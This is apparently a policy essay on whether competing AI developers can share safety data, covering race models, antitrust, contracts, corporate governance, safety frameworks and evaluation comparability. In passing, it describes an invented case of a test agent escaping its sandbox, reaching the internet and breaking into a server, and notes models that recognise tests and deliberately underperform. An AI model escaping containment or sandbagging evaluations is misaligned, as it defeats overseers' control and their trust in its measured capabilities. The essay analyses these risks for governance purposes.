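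A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue. In a hypothetical case where audits and reporting cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay 0.1% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would pay half. The incumbent could sincerely believe in the rules and still benefit from them, so critics don't need to prove bad faith.

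This is a good argument against letting leading developers write binding rules for everyone, and it applies to the industry standards body that some of them are planning. It is a weaker argument against an exchange of safety data. Developers with small safety teams would gain the most from such an exchange, if its members let them in.

Access is therefore the main difficulty. In the earlier example of six developers exchanging reports, the threat of exclusion gave each a reason to report honestly. If the six used the same power to keep out a seventh, they would deny a competitor information it needs to operate safely. Mondaq advises companies to adopt safeguards on participation and to check whether a collaboration shuts others out. A consortium could send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve only its detailed reports for members that contribute, but exclusion would then be a milder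 punishment and members would have less reason to report.

### Why knowing a rival's strength could be dangerous

The argument about racing has nothing to do with customers or prices. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

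c − s.

The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is high, differences in skill matter more than willingness to take risks.

Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

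Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing a level just below 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while a victory for the leader is worth only 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, so the follower cuts its precautions and overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win, so the leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

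The same reasoning gives the safety level in each of the model's three information settings, up to a maximum of 1:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses μ / (ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses c / (ne − e + 1), so weaker teams take fewer precautions.
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by e.

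With *μ* set at 2, these formulas produce the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 6 teams, e = 0.5 | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| 6 teams, e = 1 | 67% | 71% | 72% |

*Racing to the precipice* models an AI race in which more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. The two arguments for distance therefore conflict, because an antitrust official would usually welcome another developer, while in the model it adds to the danger. The paper's abstract also describes information as a source of risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

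In these examples, however, most of the added risk appears when teams learn their *own* capability. Real developers already know roughly how good their models are, so pooling data would move them only from the third column to the last. For two teams, this raises the chance of disaster by 4 to 9 percentage points. For six teams, the risk barely changes, and with moderate enmity it falls slightly. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when two companies are far ahead of everyone else.

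### When information lowers the risk

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why revealing rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. They model states that race to deploy a dangerous military technology. When capabilities become known, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close give up safety to win. More decisive races, in which a small lead brings a much better chance of winning, are usually more dangerous.

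Both effects also appear in the 2013 model. If enmity is 0.5, a leader that turns out to be 0.6 ahead can take full precautions, because the follower would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. A developer would need to know roughly where its rivals stand to predict the effect of publishing its test results, and it may not find out until it has published.

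In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Data that helps a weaker company improve its AI models could therefore lead it to take that risk sooner. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more hopeful bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. States might sign such a pact, but two American companies that did so would be agreeing not to compete in a particular field, which is close to dividing a market.

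### What the race models leave out

These results concern knowledge of *capability*. A pool may instead contain a method that lets teams take precautions with less loss of performance, which the 2013 model can represent with a small change. Suppose a shared method halves the amount that safety subtracts from a team's score, so that the score becomes c − s/2. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%, even though each team still knows exactly how strong the other is.

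The gain disappears if the method also raises the follower's capability by 0.1, because the lead then shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety level drops back to 0.4. Whether to share a safety method therefore depends partly on how much it improves performance. A better way to seal a test environment probably improves performance very little, but a training technique that stops an agent from ignoring its instructions may make the agent more reliable at everything, and so more valuable to a rival.

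Reports of failures raise a different problem for the models, which assume that every team knows how dangerous its own choices are. The developer in the invented case wrongly believed that its test environment was sealed. A rival with the same belief is taking a risk it didn't choose, and a warning would let it correct the mistake without falling behind. But a failure report can also reveal to rivals how capable an agent is, whether or not the developer intends it to. One example is a report that an agent found an unknown route to the internet and broke into a server.

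The 2013 model also holds enmity constant, while people who think trust grows through repeated dealings expect cooperation to reduce it. If two teams start with an enmity of 1 and know only their own capabilities, the chance of disaster is 33%. If they reveal their capabilities and enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 23%, so better relations would more than offset the danger of knowing more. The model does not show that exchanging data would improve relations that much, and a company that saw a rival use its data in a sales pitch would probably become more hostile.

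AI development in 2026 is also less like a race with a single prize. Developers release models repeatedly, customers can compare them, and a company that is behind this month can hope to lead later. Rivals can already learn a good deal about released models from published test scores, so a data pool raises the worry about racing mainly for unreleased ones. That worry is more serious if developers think one coming advance will decide the outcome.

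### Which data to hold back

The two arguments together count against a fairly small part of what developers might pool.

| Kind of data | The competition argument | The racing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Strong for unreleased models, because scores hint at release plans | Strong for unreleased models if the leaders are close |
| Test methods | Weak, unless members turn them into a costly standard for newcomers | Weak, though a test can show which abilities a developer expects soon |
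| Attacks on safeguards | Weak; this is the closest match to cyber-threat data | Weak, because a warning says little about who is ahead |
| Incident reports | Weak, if they leave out customers and product plans | Moderate, because they can show what a new model is able to do |
| Near misses | Weak, on the same condition | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Root-cause findings | Moderate, because they can disclose plans for training | Strong where the remedy also makes models more capable |

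Developers can reduce several of these risks by choosing when to share information and what to include. They can withhold scores until a model is on sale, when rivals can test it themselves. An incident report can describe the faulty safeguard but omit the model's name, its score and how long the agent took. The engineer in the invented case could tell the five rivals that a particular network setting leaves a route to the internet open, and ask them to check their own settings. Neither argument is a good reason to withhold that message.

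## How firms differ from states

Before the developer sends its warning, it can ask the five rivals to sign an agreement to use the warning only to check their own systems, and it can sue any that breaks the agreement. A government that shares a secret with another has no such remedy, because no court has reliable power over both. Keohane, like Adler and Barnett, wrote largely about how states manage without an enforcer. Companies have an enforcer, have owners and can go out of business, so the theories need some adjustment before they apply to AI developers.

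### Courts and contracts

Firms can put into a contract much of what governments have to leave to reputation. Members of a consortium can agree in advance what a company must pay if it misuses a report, and have a third party hold the money in escrow until the members meet or break the terms. They can also send disputes to private arbitration, so a company can complain that a rival leaked an incident without publicising the incident itself.

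The payment has to be large when misuse is hard to detect. Suppose a rival could gain $30 million by using a root-cause finding in its own training. If it expects a 40% chance of getting caught, a $75 million payment cancels the expected gain. If the chance is 10%, the payment has to be $300 million. American courts might refuse to enforce a sum that high, since they generally reject fixed damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss.

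Contracts therefore make sharing easier mainly where misuse leaves evidence. If a salesperson quotes a rival's incident report to a customer, the customer is a witness, but there is probably no witness when a researcher reads a root-cause finding and quietly adjusts a training run.

Companies also face legal limits that states do not. The governments in OPEC can openly agree to cut oil production, but antitrust law forbids private companies to do the same.

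### Records that investigators can demand

Agencies and courts can make a company hand over its files, which makes candour riskier. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The inquiry concerns unfair and deceptive practices, including possible harm to consumers from rogue AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, a person with knowledge of the inquiry told the New York Times that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July.

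Two weeks later an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed both companies. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A consortium would ask its members to share some of the same records.

The evidence that the inquiry extends to outside evaluators is weaker. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* cites a Reuters report that the agency was expected to examine METR, which evaluates both companies. CBS News repeats an Axios report, based on an unnamed source, that subpoenas to third-party organisations would follow. Neither cites official confirmation of this part of the inquiry.

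If the reports are right, any plan that relies on a neutral host has a weakness. Such a host analyses members' submissions but neither competes with members nor punishes them. An investigator who wanted to compare six developers could send one demand to the host instead of six to the companies. The host could delete each submission after extracting the lesson, but it would then struggle to spot patterns that emerge over several years. It would also have to stop deleting once it expected an investigation, because destroying evidence can be a crime.

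Sharing incident data also exposes firms to legal risk. If a company tells the public its testing is secure but tells its rivals about two near misses, its report to them is written evidence against its public statement, and its lawyers will edit the report with that in mind. Governments worry about spies and leaks, but a foreign court can rarely force them to open their intelligence files. For near misses and root-cause findings, this legal risk may reduce candour within a consortium more than contracts increase it.

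### Survival and time

Companies fail or get bought more often than states disappear. When SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, any reports a rival had shared with xAI in confidence would have passed to a new owner. In the earlier example of six developers, suppose there is also a 5% chance each quarter that a takeover, a failure or a new chief executive ends the exchange. The discount factor then drops from 0.9 to 0.855. If reporting is only a small burden, the longest delay in catching a cheat that the exchange can withstand falls from eight quarters to five.

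The legal form of some developers reduces this danger. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests with a wider purpose. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation, by contrast, may consider more than the price. The same article notes that few such companies trade publicly and that the others are all far smaller, so nobody knows how well the form will withstand a large bid.

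Listing on a stock exchange can both hinder and help trust between AI developers. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork by June, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listed company has more reason to fear that bad news will lower its share price. A confidential account of a serious incident could also count as inside information, so a rival's engineer who read it and then sold Anthropic shares might break the law. A consortium of developers would therefore need rules on trading, which a group of states would not. But investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so what a listed company tells them about its risks is more believable than a press release.

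Losing a market is also much less serious than losing a war. A losing company can license a rival's model or sell itself, and its staff can apply for jobs with the winner. Some rivals even profit from each other's success. Google and Amazon will hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share prospectus. Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's.

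Owning part of a rival weakens a developer's fear that the rival will gain more from a deal. In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), V is the developer's own gain, W is its rival's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a deal gives the developer 1 and its rival 3, and k is 0.6. The developer's utility is −0.2, so it refuses. If it owns a tenth of the rival, its own gain rises to 1.3 and its utility to 0.28, so it accepts. But a third company may worry that whatever it tells Anthropic will benefit Google, which owns part of Anthropic.

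All this assumes that a company that falls behind can recover. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the prospectus claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A board that believes this may treat second place almost as a state treats defeat.

### Who can make a promise

Governments often disagree internally, but a foreign ministry usually knows who can sign an agreement for the other side. It is harder to tell who can do so for an AI developer. The three companies below give final authority to quite different people.

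| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Listed public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation | Part of Alphabet, a listed company |
| Who chooses the directors | A trust chooses four of seven; the founders' 50.1% vote decides the other three | The Foundation appoints and removes all of them | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board, and its two founders have long held most of the votes |
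| Who can stop a release | The officer in charge of its safety policy approves relevant releases; the board's role is unclear | The chief executive decides; the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release | Its own management, or Alphabet's |
| What a partner might worry about | The founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board | The parent company can overrule the laboratory |

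Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company, and the company's founders helped select the first trustees. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and acts only by choosing directors. In Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier calls the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character. Frazier had also seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires the company to leave a decision on a dangerous model to the board. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official.

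OpenAI's outside check is more explicit. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's thresholds. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) adds that a special share lets the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. But the Foundation's and the company's boards have the same members except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. A campaign group's *OpenAI Report Card* criticises the conflict of interest this overlap creates.

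Formal power may also fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but employees and investors forced it to reinstate him. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, rather than to concerns about safety. A rival that wants a lasting promise from OpenAI should therefore ask both who signed it and whether the company's staff and investors would support it.

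Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory later negotiated for more independence but did not get it. DeepMind can promise to share information about a near miss, but Alphabet's lawyers can presumably block the disclosure. Alphabet's ownership also benefits a partner, since Alphabet earns most of its money from other businesses and is very unlikely to fail because one model does badly.

Employees also complicate these arrangements, sometimes to a partner's benefit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires the company to show the final unredacted versions of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and their contracts cannot stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic would find it difficult to lie to a consortium about something 200 people have read,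 but it would also find it difficult to keep a rival's secret among that many. In July 2026, the company stopped giving the full reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, citing its growth. An official who carries secrets to a rival state may face a treason charge, whereas an engineer can legally join a rival company if she leaves the documents behind.

### Commitments that a company can rewrite alone

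A partner also needs to know how long a company's internal norms will last. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. Five of the nine took effect within five months of 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

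The largest change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told Time it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

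In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone involved in the policy replies, in a personal capacity, that Anthropic could always revise it. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This account of the text is fair, but it means that rivals who treated the pause as a fixed norm had misread the policy.

An appendix to the current policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. Two of the promises apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which can fully automate or dramatically speed up Anthropic's research.

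| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | It will match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
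| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. A consortium could provide that information. If its members showed each other how well their safeguards work, they could bring the second and third promises into effect, and one company's norms would start to follow the others'. This is a good argument for starting an exchange before norms converge. But sharing test results on unreleased models might release Anthropic from the first promise, its strictest, because it could stop delaying once it learned that a rival had nearly caught up.

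OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are stricter than a right to follow the least careful company, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also said that the company might adopt its measures only if others adopted similar ones.

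Companies can also tighten their rules alone. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added monitoring, paused some training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of one kind of training. In a November essay, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, its chief executive recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay, roughly four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic was prepared to adopt on its own.

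States also break and revise commitments, but treaties often require them to give notice. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, required six months' notice from any member that wanted to leave. The United States gave that notice in May 2020. Anthropic only has to publish a revised policy by the day it takes effect, so a rival might not learn of a weaker rule until that day. A consortium could add a notice period to its contract without asking its members to adopt the same rules.

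Some of a developer's rules carry more legal weight than others. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU, while its older framework continues to cover practices that go beyond the law. If officials apply California's fines for broken frameworks only to the legal document, OpenAI can change the other practices without penalty. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that company's legal framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) lists his objections and includes a reply from Anthropic's chief executive. Rules on internal use matter for sharing because the break-in in the invented case happened during an internal test.

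### Home governments and the US–China divide

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which negotiators must satisfy both the foreign government and their own legislature, voters and interest groups. Companies in a consortium with American and Chinese members would have a similar problem, because they would have to agree with each other and each would then need its own government to tolerate the agreement.

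Before the American developer sent the warning about the faulty network setting, its lawyers would check whether export controls covered anything in it. Rules China adopted in 2021 require a Chinese company to report a security flaw in its own product to a ministry within two days of learning of it, and they restrict sending unpublished flaws abroad. It is unclear how far these rules cover AI test environments. If they do, the American developer would in effect be informing the Chinese government, and it might get few warnings back. The companies could not change either country's law by contract.

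A company depends on its home government's goodwill but cannot take it for granted. In 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Although a company can sue its own government and win, few boards would risk a second dispute by sharing safety data with a Chinese rival.

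Cooperation may still be safe for some kinds of technical work. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of joint safety research. It might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose sensitive information, or let a hostile participant do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that methods of verifying claims about AI and shared protocols, which set out common procedures, may suit rivals particularly well. Evaluations are riskier when they test whether a model can help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, because the test may contain national security information.

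These findings suggest that a consortium of developers from rival states could start with a common form for incident reports and a way to check that members fill it in honestly, leaving weapons-related tests to their governments. However, Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of cooperation rather than its benefits, and they do not claim to have found the best areas for it.

Their main historical example is encouraging. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A warning about one network setting also benefits both sides and is simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information, but an account of how an agent found the gap might meet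 neither condition.

Researchers and companies also have reasons to cooperate that governments lack. Companies in rival countries may depend on the same supply chain or want their products to work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author. Official cooperation has been much more limited. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the two governments increasingly worry about the same catastrophes, and cites an American plan for a joint protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists. These shared concerns make agreement easier to imagine, but they do not give Chinese engineers permission to contact American ones.

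### Singapore's proposal

Governments could also pool incident reports themselves. At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for interested countries to do this. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), the countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then explore how to collect and exchange it securely, and learn from the difficulties before considering anything larger. Wong used aviation as his model and wanted to include near misses.

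The sequence is close to what Adler and Barnett expect of states that do not yet trust each other much. It also avoids one obstacle that companies face, because much of the information could come from users. Wong observed that governments and businesses encounter serious failures in the models they use, but most knowledge about those models' safety comes from the developers. In the invented case, the hosting firm could tell its own government about the break-in, and other countries would hear of it whether or not the developer agreed.

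But the hosting firm doesn't know about the two earlier near misses or why the agent mistook a real server for a mock one. Countries could learn these details only from the developer, and most leading developers are American or Chinese. Neither the United States nor China signed the September declaration on controlling frontier AI that led to the meeting, as The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* points out. Participating countries could fill part of the gap through their own laws. Australia, which signed the declaration, could share what it learns from its planned reporting duty, if the new law allows.

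### Which assumptions carry over

The table applies these differences to the main assumptions behind the four views of what must come first.

| View | Assumption | For AI developers | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust grows from repeated dealings | Contact makes the parties more familiar with each other | Holds | Staff move between rivals more freely than officials do |
| | The parties last long enough to learn about each other | Weakens | Owners, leaders and whole companies can change within months |
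| | Values stay stable enough for others to rely on | Weakens | A company can rewrite its safety framework alone and at short notice |
| Institutions can work before trust | No higher authority enforces agreements | Fails within one country, which helps | Courts can award damages for misuse that someone can prove |
| | Members control who sees their records | Fails, which hurts | Investigators can subpoena the companies and perhaps a neutral host |
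| | Expected future dealings discourage cheating | Weakens | A takeover or failure can end the exchange |
| | Relative gains can block a deal that benefits both | Weakens, unless one lead decides the race | Companies can survive defeat, and some own shares in rivals |
| Outside authority must come first | Someone can compel and check disclosure | Holds within one country, fails across the US–China divide | No regulator has power over both countries' developers |
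| Rivals should share little | Each company mainly wants to beat the others | Holds for unreleased models, weakens elsewhere | An accident at one company can harm them all, and some are each other's suppliers |

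## What must be common before data can be pooled

Developers could have a sound contract, a secure channel and honest intentions, and still end up with data that none of them can use. How much they need in common depends on how they want to use the data. A warning that a network setting leaves a route to the internet requires very little in common, because an engineer at a rival can check the setting without knowing how the sender defines an incident or when it stops a test. But to learn whose safeguards work best, or whether escapes are becoming more frequent, developers have to compare or add up each other's figures, and differences in their internal norms will affect the answer.

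### Why two scores on the same test may not compare

An agent's score reflects the model and everything around it, including the scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out its commands and determines when it stops. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on a coding benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on another benchmark under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. If Anthropic published the higher figure and a rival tested an equally good model under the standard scaffold, Anthropic would appear to be almost ten points ahead.

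The scaffold does not always matter this much. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models under three scaffolds. Accuracy barely changed for two of the models, but the third scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower under one scaffold than under the other two. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction to each other's scores.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that a model's safety score can depend on the scaffold used to test it. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 points across six models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Two developers could try to calibrate their set-ups by running the same freely downloadable model through both. That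 would expose a large difference between the set-ups, but Gringras's result suggests that a correction based on one model might not be accurate for others.

Computing resources and luck also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model with the same scaffold and tasks scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of gaps below 3 points until they know the set-ups match. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A developer that runs a test five times and shares only the best result could gain several points without saying anything false.

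### A worked example with different numbers of attempts

Suppose developers A and B have equally capable models. On a hacking test with 100 tasks, each model would solve an average of 20 with one attempt at each task. A allows one attempt. B allows five and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. How much this raises B's score depends on how the chances of success are spread across the tasks.

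| Chance of solving each task in one attempt | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every task | 20% | 67% |
| 100% for 10 tasks, 20% for 50 tasks, 0% for 40 tasks | 20% | 44% |
| 100% for 20 tasks, 0% for 80 tasks | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so B solves about 67% of the tasks. A rival that saw only the two totals would think B's model was more than three times as good at hacking. To correct the error, the rival needs the result of each attempt at each task. Knowing that B allowed five attempts is not enough, because a 20% success rate on one attempt can correspond to 67%, 44% or 20% over five.

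Real models seem to be closest to the middle row. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government institutes in which two models had ten attempts at each task. On one hacking benchmark, the models solved 49% and 57% of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. In *AgencyBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 28.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 53.1% within two. A second attempt alone would be expected to raise the score to at most about 48%, so the feedback that a simulated user gave before it probably helped. A complete description of a test therefore includes any feedback given between attempts as well as the number of attempts.

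Both methods are reasonable. B's gives a better idea of how much harm a model could do, because an attacker can usually try again, while A's is more relevant to a customer who needs the right answer the first time. The two companies can keep their own methods and still pool results, as long as both record every attempt.

### Safeguards, versions and leaked answers

Developers also have to know whether a rival tested its model with its safeguards on. A test with safeguards on measures what the public can get the model to do, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring what someone who stole the model could do. Developers need to know the exact version tested too, particularly before release, when a rival may retrain its model a week after testing it.

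Scores can also rise because a model has seen the answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, blocked ways agents could look up solutions during a test, including the internet and past versions of the code they were working on. On one benchmark, this changed Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Claude Opus 4.8 Max's by 9.1 points. The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a widely used benchmark are broken.

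A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly. If only one of two models does this, the same score could mean different things. Developers would have to tell each other how they checked for this behaviour, and they could not be certain that the checks had worked.

### Recording the set-up instead of agreeing on it

Most published results leave out the details needed to judge these differences. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results and grouped them by model, benchmark and measure. In 96.5% of the groups, the reports lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and the developers filled in none. When several organisations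 reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Developers presumably have these settings on file, so a consortium could fix much of this by requiring members to share them.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) already describes a common format for recording who ran a test, on which model, under what settings, and how they calculated the score. Its designers took feedback from about 150 researchers, including some in industry. A developer can use it without changing how it tests, although a full list of tools and prompts may reveal some of its know-how.

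The joint test by government institutes suggests that common measures can be enough for pooling data. For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams first agreed on a baseline with the same tools, text limit, number of attempts and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each team then varied part of the set-up and pooled its results with the others'. They didn't need the same AI laws or a common rule about when a model is too dangerous to release. Seah and colleagues also found that changing the prompts or removing a tool had no significant effect, while raising the temperature made one model perform worse. But the teams had no products to sell and withheld the models' names, so their success is weak evidence that rival companies would be as open.

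### Defining and grading incidents

Any attempt to count incidents or look for patterns in them requires a taxonomy. In their agenda for AI security, Gekker and colleagues call a taxonomy "a prerequisite for nearly all other efforts" to share incidents, which is too strong for urgent warnings because an engineer can use those without one.

Existing schemes would classify the invented case quite differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the OECD's definitions of an incident, an event in which an AI system leads to certain kinds of harm, and a hazard, an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. The other definitions below come from *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, which compares two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, with a proposal from CSET.

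| Scheme | The break-in at the hosting firm | The two earlier runs |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | An incident if copying the passwords harmed property or breached legal rights; otherwise a hazard | Hazards, if they could plausibly have led to harm |
| AI Incident Database | An incident | Incidents, if they count as near harm |
| AIAAIC | An incident once the public knows of it | Not incidents while they stay private |
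| CSET proposal | An incident | Incidents, because the term includes near misses |

The same three events could count as three incidents, one or none, depending on the definition. AIAAIC's definition suits a public database but would be useless to a confidential exchange, because nothing its members shared privately would qualify.

Developers also need to grade severity the same way. The OECD's scale runs from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster. But *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) finds no standard method for judging severity across databases, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found it difficult to determine severity from the information in two of them. Before sharing real data, members of a consortium could each grade the same twenty invented incidents and compare their answers. This would show where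 the scale needs clearer wording without requiring anyone to reveal secrets.

Developers also need a common unit for counting incidents. If a developer runs 400 copies of an agent and 50 of them find the same gap, it could report one incident or 50. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists this as an unsolved problem, but a consortium could record both the single cause and the 50 affected runs.

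### How the most candid developer can look the most dangerous

Even when developers use the same definitions, a raw count mostly favours those that run few agents or keep poor records. In this invented example, both developers use the same definition of an escape, and an agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours in the year | 10 million | 2 million |
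| Escapes that happened | 40 | 20 |
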